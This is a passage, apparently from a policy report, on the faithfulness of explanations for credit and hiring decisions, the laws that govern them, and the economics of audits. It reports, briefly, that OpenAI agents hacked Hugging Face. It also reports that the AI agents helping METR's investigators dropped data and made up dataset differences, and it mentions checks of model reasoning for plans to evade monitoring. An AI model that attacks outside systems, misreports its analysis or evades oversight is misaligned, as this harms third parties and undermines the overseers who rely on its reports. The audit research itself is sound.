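Even then, the proof shows only that the lender ran LIME as agreed, not that the lender chose a suitable method. A correctly computed LIME explanation can still describe the model badly, and explanation tools can be manipulated into making a biased model look harmless even when they run correctly.

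### Choosing among true explanations

The choice of method gives a lender a lot of freedom. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this freedom defeats the purpose of explanations whenever the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. The provider chooses the explanation method, its settings, the model and often the reference data that the method compares the applicant with. Each choice can change the explanation, and many of them have no accepted standard that an auditor could use to object.

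In their experiments on German Credit, every applicant had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations under a common type of model. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had made the same decision. In a constructed example, comparing a person with everyone instead of with their own group moved almost all of the SHAP attribution from one feature to another.

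Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the model directly, for example for discrimination. That is good advice for finding bias, but explanations are still needed because the applicant cannot query the model and has only the letter. A lender whose model treats everyone fairly can still send false reasons. A direct test for discrimination would not reveal them, but the spot check would if the letter contains a claim the auditor can test.

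Selection is harder to catch, because every statement involved can be true. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The lender has refused her a loan and has found five changes that would have led to approval, including these two:

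| Application that would have been approved | Facts changed | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €28,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income of €26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

The first explanation would reveal that the model uses gender. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if another available one ranks higher under the provider's real criterion. If the lender's policy is to report the change that affects the fewest facts, sending the second explanation is cherry-picking. But the lender can look at the five options and then announce that it ranks them by distance, which makes the second explanation the best. Rerunning the model once would confirm either explanation.

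Hinns and colleagues used an income dataset to test whether auditors could detect this kind of selection. The simulated provider avoided explanations that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to rank explanations by distance, an auditor with the full code and random seeds could rerun the procedure and see that some reported explanations were not the best available. When the provider instead claimed to minimize the number of changed facts, the first ten cases showed no discrepancy, because many explanations tied. Eight of the first 100 cases exposed the selection. At that rate, an auditor who checked ten random cases would miss it 43% of the time, while one who checked the 59 cases of the spot check would miss it less than 1% of the time.

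The selection was much harder to detect without the random seeds. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, in which one run could change any fact and the other avoided the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer facts on average, so its explanations looked better by that measure. Ordinary variation between seeds can hide the selection. An auditor who sees only the explanations can catch it in special cases, such as when a lender claims to use a linear model but its explanations imply a pattern no linear model can produce.

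Even with full access, an auditor who reproduces an explanation confirms only that the stated procedure could have produced it. The provider may have tried other seeds, methods or criteria without reporting them. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing these choices in advance, with declared seeds and shared standards for each industry. The shared random number in *ExpProof* already stops a lender from trying new seeds after a decision, but the lender could still compare dozens of methods on old applications and commit to the one that mentions gender least often. More queries to the model would not reveal those trials, so the auditor would need either the lender's internal records or a rule prescribing one method for every lender.

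## What the laws require of explanations and audits

The main EU and US rules on explaining credit decisions require truthful explanations but do not prescribe one method for every lender. They leave lenders, regulators and courts to work out how to measure whether an explanation is truthful. The newer US state laws on auditing AI developers cover safety procedures and do not require anyone to explain a model's outputs.

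| Rule | Who has the duty | When | What they must provide | Wording on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Firm that automates the decision or the score behind it | When the person asks | The logic involved | Procedure and principles "actually applied" |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Developer of a high-risk system | Before the system goes into use | A system whose output users can interpret, with instructions | "Sufficiently transparent" |
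| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Firm that uses a high-risk system | When the person asks | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | "Clear and meaningful" |
| US Regulation B | Lender | At every refusal, or when the applicant asks | The specific principal reasons | Reasons must "accurately describe" the factors used |
| Illinois Act | Large frontier developer | Every year from 2028 | An independent audit of safety procedures | No misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
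| California SB 813 | Nobody | Voluntary | An audit of internal controls | None |

### The EU right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask a firm how it uses their data. If a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, Article 15(1)(h) gives that person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The firm has to give this information only to people who ask. If 1% of the 100,000 people whom the lender refuses each year asked, computing Shapley attributions for them would take about 10 million passes, instead of a billion for everyone refused.

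The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judgment in the Austrian phone-contract case, describes an explanation that seemed to contradict the decision. The assessment behind the refusal had found the customer not creditworthy, but according to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her, including a score, indicated very good credit. The company also said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. In 2019 another Austrian court held that the company had not explained enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that the company had met its duty, although the company had told the customer nothing more since the ruling.

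The customer went back to court, and the court appointed an expert to list what she needed to know. The list included her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted the company to supply scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers. She could use the formula to recompute her own score, and the other scores to look for signs that the company had really used a different formula.

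The Austrian court then asked the CJEU whether information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can determine whether it is accurate. If the CJEU had said yes, lenders across the EU would have had to provide something testable with every explanation. It required less, holding that the explanation must concisely and intelligibly describe the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula alone is not enough. Another part of Article 15 lets people check their personal data, such as a date of birth, but not the model's reasoning. A borrower in the EU therefore has a right to a true explanation, but not necessarily to the means of testing it.

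Under the CJEU's judgment, a firm cannot avoid the duty to explain because its calculations are complex, and Dun & Bradstreet could not rely on its equal-weighting explanation if its actual assessment worked differently. The court did not discuss computing costs. A lender could still argue that explanations are too expensive, because EU law balances data protection against other rights, including the freedom to conduct a business, but that argument looks weak given that complexity is no excuse.

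Officials can get better access than the borrower. A firm that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the borrower may see. Article 58 of the GDPR lets the authority obtain all the information it needs for its tasks. If that includes queries to the model, the authority could run the 59-decision spot check for about $15 in compute, though the judgment doesn't require it to.

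The CJEU also suggested that the Austrian court might accept a statement of how far a change in the customer's data would have changed the result. Such a statement takes little compute to produce and is easy to test, but a lender could still choose, from many true statements, the one least awkward for itself.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes that these include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness.

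Article 13 requires the firm that develops the system to make it transparent enough for the firms that use it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, which refers to its predictions, not its explanations. Where applicable, they must also describe what the system can do to help explain its output. A developer could probably satisfy this by documenting a built-in gradient tool, even if the tool's explanations are unfaithful.

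Under Article 86, people whom a decision seriously affects may ask the firm that uses the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This includes decisions that a human makes on the basis of the system's output. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it would mainly help when, for example, a loan officer refuses an application after reading a model's score. The lender might reply that the model gave a risk of 0.7, that the lender's limit is 0.62 and that the officer saw no reason for an exception. This reply describes the model's role accurately without explaining the score, and Article 86 does not clearly require more.

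Lawmakers have since delayed most of the high-risk rules, which were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Article 13's content has probably not changed, because the European Commission's proposal altered only the timing of Articles 9 to 15, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*.

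It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* describes the delay as covering Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it may have applied since August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in the delayed sections. A borrower whom a loan officer refuses in early 2027 could face a dispute about whether the right to an explanation exists yet.

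### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, apply to lenders whatever technology they use. A lender may give its reasons in the refusal notice or provide them when the applicant asks, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. A lender that gives reasons only on request may need to explain only a small share of its refusals.

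Regulation B comes closest of these rules to specifying a test. The CFPB's official interpretation accepts two ways of choosing reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or for all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

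The two methods can disagree. Suppose a lender awards points for income and length of residence:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 25 | 30 |

The applicant falls short by 10 points on income and 15 on residence compared with people who just passed, so residence is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 25 points on income and 20 on residence, so income is the main reason.

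Both methods suit a scorecard, which assigns separate points to each factor. A neural network has no such points, so the lender must first create them, for example by treating Shapley values as points. The interpretation doesn't explain how to do this, and different attribution methods can rank the same facts differently. An examiner checking whether the results were "substantially similar" would have no fixed scores to compare them with.

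In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB concluded that lenders had to give specific reasons for refusing credit even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. As JD Supra explained, a lender could not defend itself by saying that it did not understand its own methods. By that logic, a lender that could not afford faithful explanations for its model would have had to use a different one.

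The bureau withdrew this guidance, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), on May 12, 2025. The withdrawal did not change Regulation B or the official interpretation, so lenders must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons. It removed the circular's explicit statement that complexity does not excuse lenders from this requirement, though a court could reach the same conclusion from the regulation itself.

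### The annual audit in Illinois

The governor of Illinois signed the state's AI safety law in July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. They describe its annual audit as covering developers' obligations under the Act. But the text that the Illinois General Assembly passed limits the compliance audit to Section 10, which deals with the safety framework, the reports that accompany new models and the developer's statements about catastrophic risk. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections.

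The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff are in charge and have enough authority. The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Under the Act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, and its report must disclose how it manages conflicts of interest and any conflicts among the people involved. The developer chooses the auditor, and the Act does not require auditors to be accredited by the state or developers to change auditors after a set number of years. An auditor hoping for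 next year's contract may therefore still be reluctant to upset the developer.

The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not mention queries to the model or access to its weights. An auditor could argue that these are necessary, but only if the audit involves testing the model.

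Much of the audit would not require running the model. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that, before each release, staff will read the model's written reasoning in 1,000 tests and look for plans to evade monitoring. The auditor can inspect the records, interview the staff and confirm that someone acted on the results. The developer can pass these checks even if the model's written reasoning is unfaithful.

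The argument about compute cost applies to these audits only if auditors rely on interpretability evidence, meaning evidence from a model's explanations or internal computation. They could do so under Section 10, which bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires frameworks to address the risk that a model circumvents oversight. If a developer announces that circuit tracing has ruled out hidden sabotage, an auditor checking compliance with all of Section 10 may have to ask whether the circuits support that claim. The auditor would then have to pay to test the circuits' faithfulness or trust the developer. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer that honestly relied on a popular but unfaithful tool might not violate it.

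Only the state attorney general can sue for the Act's main penalties, which are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer that has to hire an auditor.

### Voluntary audits in California and a dropped audit in New York

California's governor signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The law doesn't require anyone to hire one or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. CIO Dive reported that a companion law creates a state registry of AI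 auditors.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, the bill as it stood in 2025 would have let private organizations certify developers and given certified developers legal protection. A later version, analyzed by a committee of the California State Assembly, included audits of whether an AI system itself complied with state law. The final definition covers only the internal controls, processes and systems that a firm needs for compliance, which an auditor can examine without testing the model. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that follows a recognized standard counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

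SB 813 is not limited to frontier models, so a lender could in principle ask a designated auditor to review its explanations. The review would fit the definition only if a California law also governed the refusal letters, because the definition refers to compliance with state law and Regulation B is federal. Auditors who apply for designation must submit the metrics and methods they propose to use. These could include a faithfulness test, though the law does not require one.

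New York considered a mandatory audit but dropped it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE Act bill, required an annual audit much like the one Illinois later adopted. It also required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them. The second requirement is closer to what an auditor of explanations needs, because an outsider with access to the model could repeat a test instead of only confirming that it took place.

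Lawmakers removed the audit requirement from New York's RAISE Act before the governor signed it in December 2025, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). In negotiations with the governor, they also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has sections on transparency, reporting and violations but none on audits.

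Senator Andrew Gounardes, who introduced the original bill in the Senate, proposed a new annual check in May 2026. Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits* lists the proposal as still in committee. Verifiers would compare a developer's public statements about catastrophic risk with their own findings. A state office would decide how much access the verifiers get. From 2029, developers could hire only state-accredited verifiers.

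### What courts and regulators could do with vague wording

Vague legal wording makes it easier for weak explanation tools to pass. A lender can rank its reasons with a gradient and describe them as the factors its model scored. To object, a regulator would have to choose a faithfulness test and defend that choice against a lender whose expert preferred another, and each side could be right about its own test.

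But premise 3, that the law does not demand faithfulness in a form anyone can test, is too strong for some false explanations. The CJEU required Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment it actually made, but did not name a metric for judging the explanation. Suppose a letter gives length of residence as the reason for a decision, but changing the length of residence never affects the model's output, whatever the other inputs are. A court could find the letter inaccurate without deciding which faithfulness metric is best.

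Open wording also lets courts use new evidence without waiting for new legislation. If EU lawmakers had named a method when they adopted the GDPR in 2016, they might have picked something like Guided Backpropagation, which failed the random-weights check two years later. The AI Act leaves such details largely to technical standards, which are easier to revise than a statute.

However, courts are slow to raise the standard for explanations. The first Austrian ruling against Dun & Bradstreet came in October 2019, and the CJEU answered the follow-up questions more than five years later, in a dispute over a €10-a-month contract. Few refused borrowers would pursue a case for that long. Regulators can also lower the standard, as the CFPB did when it withdrew its 2022 guidance after less than three years. A lender that had bought a more faithful explanation tool because of that guidance then had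 less reason to keep paying for it.

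## Audit budgets and practice under existing rules

A court or regulator can hold a firm to vague wording only if someone has the staff, data and computing power to test what the firm says. The 59-decision spot check described earlier costs about $15 in computation, which any regulator could afford. Investigating an AI developer can cost far more. In August 2026, three outside investigators reported on an incident at OpenAI after using about $400,000 of computation that OpenAI supplied for free.

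### Three investigators at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) came to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research nonprofit, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke with nine of its researchers and worked through about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had done and written.

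Three people working for six days is 18 working days. At $2,000 a day, their labor comes to $36,000, less than a tenth of the value of the computation. This excludes any work they did elsewhere, but the contrast with circuit tracing, where labor was the main expense, is still large.

The investigators used the computation mostly to read transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. Even if each had only a million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one and 65,000 hours to read them all. The investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis, although METR calls these agents "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another made up differences between two datasets. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of this work. More credits would have produced more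 pages to check, so the investigators' own time was probably a tighter limit than computation.

OpenAI also supplied the model that did the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident it would have detected them. Nearly all the other agents ran on an internal model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated this model and that its own researchers could not use it either. So although the investigators could read the internal model's written reasoning, they could not test its faithfulness by altering it and rerunning the model, as Lanham and colleagues did with other models.

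The amount of evidence also depended on OpenAI. For the first two visits, it provided about 285 selected transcripts. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back and added a set of 1,196 that it had found with a simple search. It also raised the limit on how fast they could use its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. At the lower limit, a spot check of the lender would take 22 seconds, but recomputing Shapley attributions for all 100,000 refusals would take nine days, longer than the investigators spent on site. At the higher limit, the full recomputation would take 22 hours.

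OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published report, and it limited verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that concern about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, which were unflattering to OpenAI.

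The free credits may be the easiest part of this dependence to remove. They were worth 0.08% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which Illinois will require audits, so a developer could pay such a sum into a fund that it does not control. The auditor's need for the developer's goodwill to get a second visit is harder to remove. The legal right to necessary materials in the Illinois Act would help, but the developer would still know much better than the auditor which materials exist.

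Spending more money also cannot quickly produce experienced auditors. In Krywko (2026), *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. He thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, because even a million documents can be useless. But he also warns that auditors who work alongside a company's staff, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just proposed, may become friends with them and find it harder to criticize the company. Krywko reports that no standard yet defines a rigorous audit, so a developer and its auditor have to agree on how much work is enough.

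### Explanation tools for lenders

Lenders are a better test of what firms do when they must explain decisions, because US law already requires lenders to give reasons and software companies sell tools for doing so. The nonprofit FinRegLab and Stanford researchers tested some of these tools. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) report that seven companies applied their tools to the same four credit models, which the research team had built from real US credit records from 2009 to 2017. The models ranged from a logistic regression with more than forty features to a neural network with several hundred. The team also ran three open-source methods, listed in an earlier paper from the project (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022) as SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. Permutation importance shuffles a feature's values among applicants and measures how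 much worse the model predicts.

Each tool had to identify the features behind individual refusals. The researchers then checked whether the model also tended to refuse other applicants who were similar on those features. In a second test, they changed the identified features in the applicant's favor and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. They compared this with the effect of changing random features, or features closely correlated with the identified ones.

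Some tools did well on these tests, but others did no better than choosing features at random. Random choice should be very easy to beat when a model has hundreds of features, most of which probably matter little to any one applicant. A lender using one of the weak tools could send letters with reasons little better than random ones, and applicants would have no way of noticing.

The weak tools struggled with simple models as well as complex ones. The errors on simple models were probably not due to saving computation, because a logistic regression can be explained accurately with little computation and no post-hoc tool. The gap between the best and worst tools did widen on the complex models, as the five-step argument predicts, but Blattner and Spiess attribute this to how people set the tools up, which matters more when the model is complicated. Their scores for fidelity, consistency and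 usability do not show whether the better tools used more computation.

The better tools also tended to agree with one another. Most of their remaining disagreements on complex models disappeared once the researchers grouped related features, for example by treating mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late as a single factor. This is more encouraging than the conflicts that Krishna and colleagues found, and grouping suits refusal letters, which give broad reasons. However, the data provider had hidden the names of some features, so the researchers could not test the last step, turning features into the wording of a letter. They also had no list of true reasons, so they could only rank the tools against each other and against the random and correlated features.

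The project also found that explanations were of limited use for making models fairer. Lenders have traditionally looked for the features that contribute most to racial or other disparities and dropped or changed them. When Blattner and colleagues dropped the features that two of the companies' tools had flagged, the models became less accurate without becoming much fairer. Automated searches through many alternative models worked better. A lender that mainly wants a fairer model therefore has little reason to pay for more faithful explanations, unless it also needs them for its letters.

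FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) describes lenders' practices, drawing on interviews with banks, technology firms, consumer advocates and regulators. Some lenders limit how complex a model can be, some add post-hoc explanations and some do both. They may use open-source code or buy a vendor's platform. Blattner and Spiess add that many lenders had delayed or restricted their use of machine learning because they were unsure whether they could trust the models and comply with the rules. A duty to explain can thus lead a firm to choose a simpler model instead of a complex one with an explanation that takes little compute, which the five-step argument leaves out.

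### Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to commission a yearly independent audit of certain automated hiring tools and publish a summary of the results. They must also tell applicants that they use such a tool. These audits measure outcomes and do not test explanations. They are still useful evidence about compulsory audits, because the calculation requires almost no computing power. For a tool that selects applicants, it is

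impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group.

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. Federal regulators generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The arithmetic is easy to automate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino's auditing firm built software for this law, which they describe in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025).

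Few employers appear to have published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for these documents from 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Some employers with no report were probably right that the law did not cover them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use identical software and only one be covered, depending on how they describe their hiring process. A missing report therefore does not prove a violation, and outsiders cannot calculate how many employers broke the law. The sample also consisted mainly of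 employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so other employers may behave differently.

The published results looked favorable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many, if not most, tools on the market would have ratios below 0.8. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The researchers also learned of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before their search began, though the employer may simply have stopped using the tool in the city.

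A larger collection gave a less favorable picture. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. The search took a team of six people hundreds of hours. The audits came from eleven auditors and covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. About 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single ratio below 0.8 is enough to put it in the 53%.

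Many of the reported ratios were also uncertain, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x further applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in the range

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x).

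Suppose the tool in the earlier example also assessed 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 45 / 150 = 0.30, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.6. If the tool selected all 50, the ratio would be about 1.27. Under such extreme assumptions, 70% of the ratios in the audits that disclosed the number of missing records could have been below 0.8. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

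Some audits may not have measured the tool's behavior. The law lets auditors use test data when there are too few real applications, and 16% of the audit reports relied on such data. In at least one case, the test data were scores from a random number generator. Random scores put about half of every large group above the median, so the impact ratios come out close to 1 however biased the real tool is. Such an audit resembles a plausible but unfaithful explanation. Running a hiring tool on a few thousand invented applications would normally take very little computation, so a shortage of computing power probably doesn't explain the shortcut.

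Lack of access is a more likely one. Most employers lease their tools, and *Null Compliance* notes that neither they nor their auditors can usually see the vendor's system or training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let auditors or standards bodies decide how an auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer can even rely on an audit that pools data from other employers and contains little or none of its own.

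### How the city checked the audits

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency responsible had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It also relied on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency.

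If all 17 problems were real and included the one the agency found, the agency's detection probability was at most 1 in 17, or about 6%. By the deterrence condition used earlier, the penalty would then have to be about 16 times the employer's gain from a defective audit, even if the city checked every employer. More computing power would not have helped the agency, because it had the published reports and needed no model access to find these problems.

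The law's highest fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. With a detection probability of 1 in 17, the expected fine would be about $32,000, far more than the computing cost of a spot check. But this again assumes that the city checks everyone. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their review in 2025, which suggests that the real expected fine was close to zero. An employer that cared only about fines would then have no reason to spend even $15 on a better audit.

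These results come from a period of weak enforcement, and employers may behave differently now. The agency agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has since gained funding and staff, and that its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has brought a more aggressive approach from the Federal Trade Commission.

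### Why firms settled for weak evidence

In the New York evidence, the clearest motive for hiding an audit is legal risk. Hiding it doesn't recover what the employer paid for it. But a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a federal regulator bring a discrimination case, and *Null Compliance* notes that such cases can cost far more than the city's fines. Lawyers may therefore advise a client that breaking the publication rule is safer than following it. The evidence for this is indirect because it comes from what auditors said about unnamed clients, but it fits the shortage of unfavorable reports in the law's first months.

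Convenience probably played a part too. The 18 employers with audit reports in *Null Compliance* had only 13 different reports, because some had posted the same report as their vendor. Reusing a report saves the employer money and effort but very little computation.

Lenders seem more likely to choose a weak tool out of ignorance. A lender cannot easily tell a good tool from one that does no better than chance without a test like the one Blattner and Spiess designed, and they say that current oversight gives lenders no clear guidance on choosing or setting up a tool. Krishna and colleagues found that practitioners do not reliably test tools themselves.

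None of these studies varied the price of computation, so they cannot isolate its effect on what firms choose. The price probably mattered little in the cases they cover, because the credit models were small and the hiring audits needed only simple arithmetic. Firms that make decisions with large language models could behave differently. The OpenAI investigation shows that computation can limit what an auditor can read, but it provides little evidence about how a firm would choose its explanation tools. A direct test would give some lenders free computing credits, leave others to pay the normal price, and compare how faithful the two groups' refusal letters are.

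## How a firm chooses between cheap and faithful explanations

Until someone runs that experiment, theory is the main guide to how much compute prices affect a firm's choice. In the simplest theory, the firm picks the tool that would cost it less in total over a year.

Suppose the firm owes N explanations a year. A faithful explanation costs c₁ and a cheap one costs c₀. An audit takes place with probability a and exposes the cheap tool with probability d, the detection probability. The firm then pays a fine F. Faithful explanations may also bring the firm a private benefit B each year, for example by revealing faults in its model. The yearly totals are

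cheap tool: N × c₀ + a × d × F

faithful tool: N × c₁ − B

so the faithful tool costs less if

N(c₁ − c₀) < adF + B.

The left side is the cost gap for the whole year, and the right side is the expected fine plus the private benefit. When B is zero, this is the earlier deterrence condition for a lender with nothing to hide, applied to a year's letters instead of a single letter.

### How many explanations the firm owes

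The numbers in this example are invented. A faithful explanation costs 10 cents and a cheap one costs a hundredth of a cent. The chance of an audit is 5%, the fine is $5 million and the private benefit is zero.

| Explanations a year | Detection probability | Cost gap | Expected fine | Less costly tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 20% | $99,900 | $50,000 | Cheap |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | $99,900 | $125,000 | Faithful |
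| 10,000 | 20% | $999 | $50,000 | Faithful |

A firm producing a million explanations switches to the faithful tool once the detection probability passes 40%. The choice depends on the dollar gap between the two tools' costs, so the thousandfold ratio between their prices hardly matters. If the cheap tool were free, the ratio would be infinite, but the gap would grow by only $100.

The last row is for a firm that explains a decision only on request, assuming that 1% of people ask. The share could be higher among people the firm has refused. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) found that explanations of what would have changed a decision were unpopular with users except after a bad outcome, such as a refused loan. But people who like this type of explanation may not take the trouble to request one.

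A lender that sends reasons with every refusal must produce far more explanations. In *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) extrapolate from a single quarter to estimate that US lenders refuse about 15 million credit card applications a year. At the invented prices, faithful explanations for all these refusals would cost the industry about $1.5 million a year more than cheap ones.

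The number of explanations matters this much only because the fine is fixed. If the fine were instead $5 per unfaithful letter, it would still total $5 million for a million letters, but only $50,000 for 10,000. At 20% detection, the expected fine for 10,000 letters would be $500, less than the $999 cost gap, so the firm would choose the cheap tool after all. Setup costs also weaken the effect of volume. If engineers charged $60,000 a year to run the faithful tool, the firm would again prefer the cheap one at 20% detection, even with only 10,000 letters.

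The condition also assumes that auditors never punish a faithful explanation by mistake. If their test wrongly fails the faithful tool with probability e, choosing that tool reduces the firm's expected fines by only a(d − e)F. If the test fails the cheap tool 50% of the time and the faithful one 20% of the time, this reduction falls from $125,000 to $75,000, and the firm goes back to the cheap tool. Such mistakes are a real possibility because reasonable faithfulness tests can contradict each other.

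### When a clearer model helps the auditor

In the example, the firm's choice of tool affects neither how often the regulator audits nor how much an audit finds. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, drop both assumptions. Their firm runs a model that may break the rules without the firm's knowledge. It chooses the model's explainability x, which is how easily a person could find misconduct in it, and the probability q that the model complies with the rules. With a, d and F as before, the firm minimizes

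C(x) + Ψ(x, q) + (1 − q) × a × d(x) × F.

C(x) is the cost of making the model clearer or more obscure than it would be without regulation, including engineers' time and any loss of accuracy. Ψ is the cost of complying, which falls as the model becomes easier to understand. The last term is the expected fine. The probability of detection can depend on x, because a model that is clear to its owner may also be clear to an auditor.

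The firm adds explainability until the cost of a little more equals the benefit:

C′(x) = −Ψₓ − d′(x) × (1 − q) × a × F.

The term −Ψₓ is what the firm saves on compliance, and the next term is the extra fine the firm can expect because the auditor sees more. If explainability does not help the auditor, d′ is zero and audits always encourage the firm to invest in explainability. If explainability helps the auditor a lot and the firm only a little, the firm makes its model less explainable than it would without audits.

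The regulator chooses how often to audit by weighing the cost of audits against K, the damage from misconduct that nobody catches. With simple cost functions, Lambin and Raizonville find that the firm invests in explainability when

d³KF > 4d′.

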